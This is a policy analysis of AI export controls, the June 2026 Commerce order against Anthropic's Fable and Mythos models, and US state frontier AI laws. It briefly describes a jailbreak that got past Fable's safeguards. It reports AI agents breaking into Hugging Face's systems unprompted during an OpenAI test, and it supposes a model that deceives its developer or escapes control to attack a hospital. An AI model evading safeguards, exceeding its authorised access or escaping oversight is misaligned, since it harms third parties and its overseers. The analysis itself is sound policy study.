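Trusted data centres could get more chips through a scheme for "validated end users". A data centre's owner and operator both had to pass a government review and disclose, among other things, any business with governments or militaries in Tier 3 countries. They also had to commit to security measures for the chips and data, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and staff checks. A company based in a Tier 1 country could then receive chips without a quota and install them in Tier 1 or Tier 2 countries, but it could put no more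 than 25% of its AI computing power in Tier 2 countries as a group and no more than 7% in any one of them. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the US. A second version let companies from Tier 2 countries qualify for one country at a time, with a limit on each company's computing power in each country.

The security measures also applied to weights. A US developer could store its weights in a data centre in Brazil without a licence, because its headquarters were in Tier 1 and Brazil was not in Tier 3, but only if the site met those standards. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for most of the rule.

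Two other provisions show that BIS thought carefully about weights. Sharing weights with permanent, regular employees of a company from a Tier 1 country did not count as a deemed export, so an American developer would not have needed a licence to share them with its Chinese or Iranian engineers. Weights could also fall under US law if a foreign developer used controlled chips to train a closed model above the threshold, even if no American had worked on them.

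The AI Diffusion rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. In June 2026, lawyers still described the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review wrote that BIS had rescinded it, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) referred only to a policy of non-enforcement.

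The Diffusion Rule was far more predictable than what replaced it in practice, because a developer could read the threshold, the exemptions and the country lists before making plans. It was also very complex, and nobody found out whether BIS could enforce it. It targeted the theft or transfer of weights, so it would have done little about a foreign customer misusing a model through the developer's servers, which became the issue a year later.

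### How chip exports are conditioned

Export conditions on chips predate those on models. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China, Hong Kong and Macau, and tightened the controls several times before the Diffusion Rule extended them worldwide. Because that rule is not being enforced, the main conditions are a chip's technical performance, its destination and who will use it. BIS can add others by letter, as it did for some of Nvidia's sales to China in 2025, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

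The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat cloud computing as an export, so a foreign company may be able to rent computing power on American chips that it cannot buy. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict such rentals.

Export conditions could also depend on how secure a chip is. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written for the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook by Tao Burga of the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed cutting the licence-free allowance for buyers in some Tier 2 countries from about 1,700 chips a year to 200. Buyers could still get the full 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. One such feature would locate a chip by timing how long it takes to answer a signal from a known server, which would show whether smugglers had moved it to another region. An owner could take the chip offline, but its failure to respond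 would alert officials.

The proposal would have changed an exception that the Diffusion Rule created, so it lost its legal basis when BIS abandoned the rule. The principle could still work with a new exception, and it gives chipmakers a commercial reason to build in safeguards. BIS did something similar in 2016, when it relaxed export rules for sensitive data that companies protected with strong encryption. The large American cloud providers then built services to that standard.

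### The order against Fable and Mythos, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public got Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking, and a small group of Glasswing partners got Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

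Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

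On Friday 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company a letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic now needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreign customers inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

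Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not restrict. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It also repeated that it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that the power came from a law with a fair and transparent process.

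**14–18 June.** By Sunday, Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington, and more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Company staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, but on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access. The same day, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other available models could do the same things, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

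On 26 June, Lutnick's second letter partly answered the last question. He wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners. Anthropic could share Mythos 5 without a licence with the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 organisations, all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed under the full restriction.

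On 30 June, a third letter withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, but continued to negotiate access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

The clearest technical change in those 18 days was a new classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks faster, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

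Supporters of the order can fairly claim that it got results in under three weeks. But Lutnick did not publish the test that Anthropic had to pass, so other developers cannot tell whether the classifier, the promises or the political damage from the shutdown decided the outcome.

### Disagreement about the motive

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

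David Sacks, Trump's informal adviser, agreed that the jailbreak prompted the order but considered it much more serious than Anthropic did. He alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. The accounts differ on how much more the jailbroken model helped an attacker than other models already did. Anthropic has published its comparison, and the government has not published one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to test.

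Others link the order to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The Washington Post reported a dispute over Glasswing's partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. According to the summary of that report in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, officials began to consider export controls when Anthropic took several days to name the new partners. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such links.

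Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

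These explanations can all be partly true. The jailbreak does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, although Mythos 5 and Fable use the same underlying model. Suspicion of a partner explains the restrictions on Mythos but not those on Fable. The letter's legal reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The letter described no incident, so it is hard to judge whether the restrictions matched the danger.

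### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered an export-control basis at least plausible.

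The main difficulty is that using a model may not be an export. When a software engineer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, the engineer sends text to a server and receives text back, but the model stays on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that a merely theoretical chance of access to technology does not count as a release.

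The Commerce Department could answer that a model differs from ordinary cloud software because a rival can copy some of its capabilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this answer is weak, because skilled people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule.

A better argument is that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the instructions could be controlled technology, and sending them to Toronto would be an export in the normal sense. But this would only justify controlling some answers. To ban all foreign access on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably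 keep dangerous answers from foreign users. Whether it could show this depends on the severity of the jailbreak, which is disputed.

The letter's scope has also drawn objections. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, but the letter required a licence for Canada and Japan too. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the section this way. The firm also notes that Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as the item it might control, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled the model itself. The letter did not identify which controlled products the model was needed to make or use.

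The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, Commerce can act very quickly, but no other agency has to check its evidence.

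Anthropic might also have argued that the export rules exempt software already widely available to the public. This argument would have suited Fable better than Mythos, but the company's other argument weakens it, because if customers never receive the model, it is harder to claim that the model has been widely distributed. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did challenge the order.

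Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for such access and penalise violations, but officials would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in late June, when the campaign group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) as a way to stop adversaries from using the cloud to access chips they cannot legally buy.

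Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That is fair evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes write a bill to settle doubt about an existing power. The old BIS opinions are stronger evidence, because they are the agency's own reading of its rules. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still need a sound basis for treating Fable as a controlled item, because the bill covers remote access only to items already under export control.

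Commerce could publish a control list entry for powerful models, so that developers would know which technical features brought a model under control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for technology without a permanent entry. The administration could instead have used the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services to Russia, but according to Harvard Law Review, that legal basis is even weaker. Sanctions law protects "informational materials" such as publications, and a chatbot's answers may qualify.

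### A letter compared with a licence for release

A licence for release and an export-control letter both stop a company from acting without permission, but they differ in nearly every practical respect.

| | Export-control letter, as in June 2026 | Licence for release, as in the 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official decides that a named company's model poses an unacceptable risk | A developer wants to release a model that the law covers |
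| Reach | Foreign persons anywhere, including the developer's staff | All customers, American or foreign |
| Speed | Hours, usually once the model is in use | Weeks or months, before anyone outside can use it |
| Publicity | Private unless someone leaks it | Public law, though some tests may be classified |
| Lifting | Another letter, when officials are satisfied | Approval after testing, or in one bill when the review deadline passes |

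The difference in reach matters most when the danger is a jailbreak. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and export law does not restrict an American who uses a model at home. The June order kept Fable from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. If that lets the company sort its users by citizenship, a future order could leave a dangerous model available to everyone in the United States except foreigners.

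Another weakness of export controls is that they can keep a developer's own staff from working on a model. A licence for release usually lets the developer's engineers keep working while they wait for approval. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The Diffusion Rule avoided this by exempting permanent employees.

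The letter can restrict a model that is already public. This is an advantage because a reviewer who misses a dangerous skill needs some way to act afterwards, and a licensing law without an emergency power would be worse for this purpose. But letters work poorly as a permanent system because they give developers no standard to meet before launch. The June order came three days after a release that officials had reportedly approved. Companies and governments abroad cannot plan around such orders. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the European Commission warned the United States not to discriminate. Export controls make most sense as an emergency tool with a short time limit, alongside published rules for ordinary releases.

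### Model X under the 2025 rule and under a letter

If the Diffusion Rule had remained in force, the company could have worked out in advance whether Model X was controlled. Model X is a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, so its weights would be on the control list under 4E091, unless matching the best open-weight model took more than 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS would not have needed to know anything about Model X's hacking capabilities.

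The company could store the weights at a secure data centre in Germany or Brazil without a licence. A British bank could have its own copy on the same security terms. A Polish bank would need a licence and would probably not get it, and the company could not export the weights to China. The company's permanent employees could work with the weights whatever their citizenship, but a foreign contractor might need a licence. The rule would not affect customers in Warsaw who only sent questions to Model X over the internet, because it controlled the weights and not the answers.

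Suppose that BIS has no such rule, and a security firm tells the Treasury that Model X's safeguards have a flaw. The letter could arrive the next day, regardless of whether Model X took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train. The company would have to stop serving the British bank, the Polish bank and a Canadian student in Boston, and lock out its own foreign engineers, or apply for a licence for them.

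If the company could not check users' nationality, it would have to shut Model X down for American hospitals and utilities as well. If it could check, an American user who knew about the vulnerability could keep exploiting it until the company's remaining engineers fixed it. The company could ask BIS what it had to do to get the order lifted, but if it thought it had already done enough, it would have no published standard to cite.

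## The case for regulating companies and uses instead of models

The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic named two models, and a stronger successor with a new name would presumably have needed another letter. Registers and licences have a similar problem, because someone has to decide which models they cover and when a changed model counts as a new one. For this reason, some critics would regulate the few companies that build the strongest systems, or harmful uses of any system, instead of models.

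### Why the company might be a better target

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating companies. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law. Entity-based regulation applies to a developer because of some fact about the developer, such as how much it spends on research. Model-based regulation applies because of a feature of the model, and use-based regulation applies because of what someone does with the model.

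Supporters of regulating companies and uses begin with how quickly models change. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which improve their answers by using more computing power after a user asks a question. o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Legislators had reasonably expected the next dangerous models to be bigger, but the industry found another way to improve models.

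Models also work in combination with tools and with each other. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They imagine a developer with two models, a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. A regulator examining either model alone could miss the risk of combining them.

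A law about models would not cover dangers that arise from something other than a model's features. For example, a foreign state might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish an internal check.

Instead of using compute thresholds, regulators could cover any model that shows dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such abilities often appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which ones matter. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since they escape the law as long as they find none. This is a good objection to relying on companies' own tests, but it has less force when the government does the testing, as the NSA does for hacking skills under Executive Order 14409.

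Regulating AI companies instead of models would resemble banking law. Regulators can approve medicines one by one because a medicine rarely becomes riskier through something the manufacturer does after making it. But a bank's safe product can quickly become dangerous if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Developers of closed models are more like banks, since they keep changing the model, its safeguards and its tools after release. The comparison fits open-weight models less well, because developers have little control over them once people have downloaded them.

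Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. Legislators can follow changes in such a small group more easily than changes in training methods, so they would need to update the trigger less often. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one.

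The company's duties would then cover everything it does. It might report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or deploying, and report big decisions in between. Nobody would have to rule on whether an update had produced a "new model", because the duties would apply either way.

The paper deliberately leaves open how strict the duties should be. They could be limited to disclosure or resemble the constant inspections and operating licences of nuclear power plants. Entity-based regulation is therefore compatible with licensing, and a company that favours it in the hope of lighter rules may find that a legislature imposes stricter ones than it expected.

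### Rules on harmful uses

Use-based regulation is appealing because it can punish harmful uses of an AI model without restricting the model itself. For example, a model that helps a bank's staff test the bank's security by breaking into its systems can also help a thief break in, but a law against unauthorised hacking punishes only the thief. Regulators who already understand banks or hospitals can also write rules for AI in those sectors.

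Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, takes this view by default, because he thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and prefers to govern AI sector by sector with existing laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, want Congress to govern the national AI market and the states to police harmful uses within their borders. They wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and has an interest in light rules for developers.

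Much American AI law already regulates specific uses of AI. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes state rules for companion chatbots, which simulate ongoing relationships with people, and for AI in mental health care. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, puts duties on those who develop or deploy systems for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education.

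Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can burden the economy more than rules for developers, because they reach far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users (except small businesses) to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. The definition was so broad that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill could avoid that result, so the example is better evidence against HB 1709 than against use-based rules in general.

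Their other objection is harder to answer by redrafting. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users can seldom detect this, and they may be the ones deceived. The Hugging Face breach in 2026 raises the same problem, since the agents broke in during an internal test at OpenAI and no customer had asked them to. Laws against hacking are mainly meant for deliberate crime. They remain essential for that, but they do little about a model's unintended actions or about criminals whom the police cannot reach.

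### The open-weight objection to model lists

Supporters of open-weight models object to lists of restricted models because most of the conditions assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers. A vetting requirement therefore costs a closed developer some money but makes an open developer's way of distributing a model illegal. Small firms and universities that adapt downloaded models would have to rent access from a few large companies, on those companies' terms. The list would protect the market position of companies that are already ahead.

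Compliance costs can have a similar effect. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that during the debate on the Illinois frontier law, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. But the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and nearly all companies of that size have lawyers. His complaint is a better argument for keeping such a revenue test than for opposing the law.

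A revenue test resolves only part of the objection. If a law required every model with Model X's skills to be available only to vetted users, a small open-weight developer would still have to keep its weights private. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the model's skills are new. If people can already download models with the same skills, restricting one more protects almost nobody and helps the large closed developers. But treating open and closed releases differently is reasonable when the skills are new, because officials would worry that an open developer cannot withdraw its model after release.

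Exempting small companies also does little about the power of the big ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today, but they call such rules wholly incomplete. The same companies depend on cloud services, app stores and personal data, markets that the US government never properly regulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would require safety tests, encourage competition and protect data.

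### What three states have enacted

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that come close to regulating companies, but they use both training compute and company revenue as triggers. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois law use the same two tests.

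New York does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build products on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revenue test will matter more as training runs grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

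Large developers have the heaviest duties. In California, each must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

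The law requires a company to follow its own published framework, and a company that breaks it can be fined. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the law does not require the framework to be good, and a company can rewrite an inconvenient promise and explain why.

California's law also requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. This part of the law still depends on deciding when a modified model counts as new, which Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. The law lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides this.

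None of the three laws requires official approval before release. A company that has published its documents can release a model it has itself assessed as dangerous, unless the release would violate its framework. Open-weight developers can also comply. California's definition of deployment includes letting others copy a model, and the security duties apply to unreleased weights, so publishing the weights is lawful.

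| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
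| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million for repeats |

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives the dates for New York, and the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives those for Illinois. Two of Illinois's requirements start a year early, in January 2027. Companies may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must state each year who owns them. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

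The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined, though a company that breaks several duties can owe several fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that a developer could face several fines in one day in New York and Illinois, because neither state clearly caps the daily total.

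Employees may be a better source of information than the reports. California forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on what the company has done. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Illinois has similar protections. New York's law does not cover whistleblowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

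*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's October comparison of the three laws, concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi reaches a similar view. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims, which gives legislators evidence for later laws.

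The evidence the state collects depends on what companies must report, and California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the July FRONTIER bill uses the same threshold for catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent breaking into another company's systems and copying its data might therefore not count. Ziosi lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that became real in the law's first year, and wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

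### Ball on the June 2026 controls

The federal government took a very different approach in June 2026, and Ball objected at once. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, he argued that Executive Order 14409 had created an involuntary licensing regime under the name of voluntary testing. As evidence he cited the withdrawal of Fable and the limited release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

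The withdrawal of Fable is weaker evidence about the order than Ball suggests, because the Commerce Department relied on export control law, which it could have used without the order. GPT-5.6 fits his description better. The distinction may matter little to a company that gets a call from the government.

Published requirements would answer Ball's main complaint, even if they were part of a licence. His criticism is therefore compatible with his earlier paper, which did not rule out strict oversight of large developers. The criticism applies most strongly to improvised control of individual models. The California law imposes weaker duties, but a company can read all of them before it starts training.

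### A dangerous model from a small or foreign developer

Suppose a firm with 30 employees and $5 million in spending takes a model that anyone can download, trains it further on hacking and publishes the result. The firm falls far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger, and if the combined training took less than 10^26 operations, none of the three state laws applies. Even if a small firm did cross the compute threshold, California would require only the short report, incident reports, honest statements and protection for whistleblowers, and the law's civil fines apply only to large developers. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need another law.

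According to Mondaq, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, wherever it is based. A large Chinese developer could therefore have to publish a framework and a report under California's law, but it could do so and still lawfully release dangerous weights. If it ignored the law, California's Attorney General would have to sue and then collect the fine from a company that might have no property in the United States.

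Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous systems behind the frontier. A second company-based law with a lower trigger might work if only a manageable number of firms built such systems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close cooperation between countries. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by giving defenders the strongest models. They also argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the newest systems create risks that older ones do not.

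Model lists cannot control the foreign laboratory either, since no American list or licence can stop it from publishing weights abroad. A law that required approval for any model with strong hacking skills would cover the small American firm, whatever it spent, but officials could block a release only if they knew about the model beforehand. A firm of 30 people could easily escape their notice, though the prospect of breaking the law might deter an honest one.

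Company-based rules can also help indirectly, because the largest developers usually reach a dangerous ability first. Governments could learn from their reports what smaller firms may soon be able to build. That warning would give defenders some of the head start that trusted access is meant to provide. California's reports would give that warning only if they described the new ability clearly, but the law lets companies withhold details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

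In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan say it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, although they would want legislators to write such a trigger with caution. Combining this trigger with a spending test would cover a small firm with a dangerous system without burdening every startup. The state laws test only revenue, so a well-funded new company with no sales would escape their main duties. Baker Botts explains that Anthropic's draft federal bill follows a framework that also counts spending. It would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

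### What California would require for Model X

Model X's 2 × 10^26 operations would make its developer a frontier developer from the day the training run began. If the company earned $2 billion last year, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework covering Model X. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chose, it would also have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of the model.

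If the company released Model X on 1 March, it would have to publish the transparency report by that day. The report would give basic facts, such as the intended uses and any restrictions on customers, and summarise the company's tests for catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers. Offering Model X only to a few banks so that they could repair their systems would still count as deployment and require the report, but lending it to a laboratory mainly for evaluation would not.

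The company would not need anyone's permission, and the nationality of its staff and customers would not matter. A false statement about its compliance could cost it up to $1 million, whereas a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching the EU's rules. If its revenue were $400 million, the company would still have to disclose basic facts about the model, report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but it would not have to write a framework or summarise its risk assessments.

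If a ransomware gang got past Model X's safeguards and used it to lock a hospital's computers, the company would probably not have to report the attack to California, even if a patient died. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the gang would be directing it. If Model X escaped the company's control and attacked the hospital by itself, and a patient died, the company would have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if more lives were in immediate danger.

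## The case for protective listing: cultural property and civilian data centres

Official listing usually means extra work or a smaller market for a developer. Protective listing reverses the incentive, because owners may want the protection enough to accept limits on how they use their property. In wartime, such a list can also settle in advance whether a building is being used for military purposes, which soldiers otherwise have to judge quickly. A list of this kind already exists for monuments and museums, and attacks on commercial data centres in 2026 raise the question of whether a similar list could cover the buildings that run AI models.

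### The conditions for enhanced protection

The Hague Convention of 1954 protects cultural property in war. A treaty of 1999 that supplements it, the Second Protocol, created a higher level called enhanced protection and an international list of the sites that have it. Article 10, which Britain reprints in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2024), sets three conditions:

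- The site must be cultural heritage "of the greatest importance for humanity".
- The country's own laws must recognise its exceptional value and give it the highest level of protection.
- Nobody may be using it for military purposes or to shield military sites, and the state that controls it must declare that nobody will.

A cathedral would fail the last condition if its crypt held an ammunition store, or if the government refused to rule out putting ammunition there later.

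Only a state with jurisdiction or control over a site can request a listing. Other states and expert organisations may recommend a site, and the committee that runs the list can then invite a request. The committee consists of twelve states elected by the treaty's members. It informs all treaty members of each request, and they have 60 days to object based on specific facts about the three conditions. An objection raises the majority needed for a listing from two-thirds to four-fifths, so three states could block it if all twelve voted. Committee members cannot vote on property affected by a war they are fighting in.

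When war breaks out, a country involved can ask for provisional protection. The committee may then grant it before checking the country's domestic law, but the conditions on importance and military use still apply.

### Immunity and how a site loses it

Enhanced protection forbids attacks on a site and forbids the side that holds it from using the site or its immediate surroundings to support military action. Anyone who intentionally breaks either rule commits a crime. A member state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite the person or refer the case to its own prosecutors.

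Ordinary cultural property has some protection under the same treaty, but the rules for attacking a listed site are stricter.

| | Ordinary cultural property | Property under enhanced protection |
|---|---|---|
| What exposes it to attack | Its function has made it a military objective | Its use has made it a military objective |
| When an attack is allowed | No feasible alternative offers a similar military advantage | An attack is the only feasible way to end the military use |
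| Who may order it | Normally the commander of a battalion or larger force | The highest operational level of command |
| Warning | Advance warning if circumstances permit | Advance warning, and reasonable time for the other side to stop |

The rules on command and warning for listed sites give way if immediate self-defence leaves no time for them.

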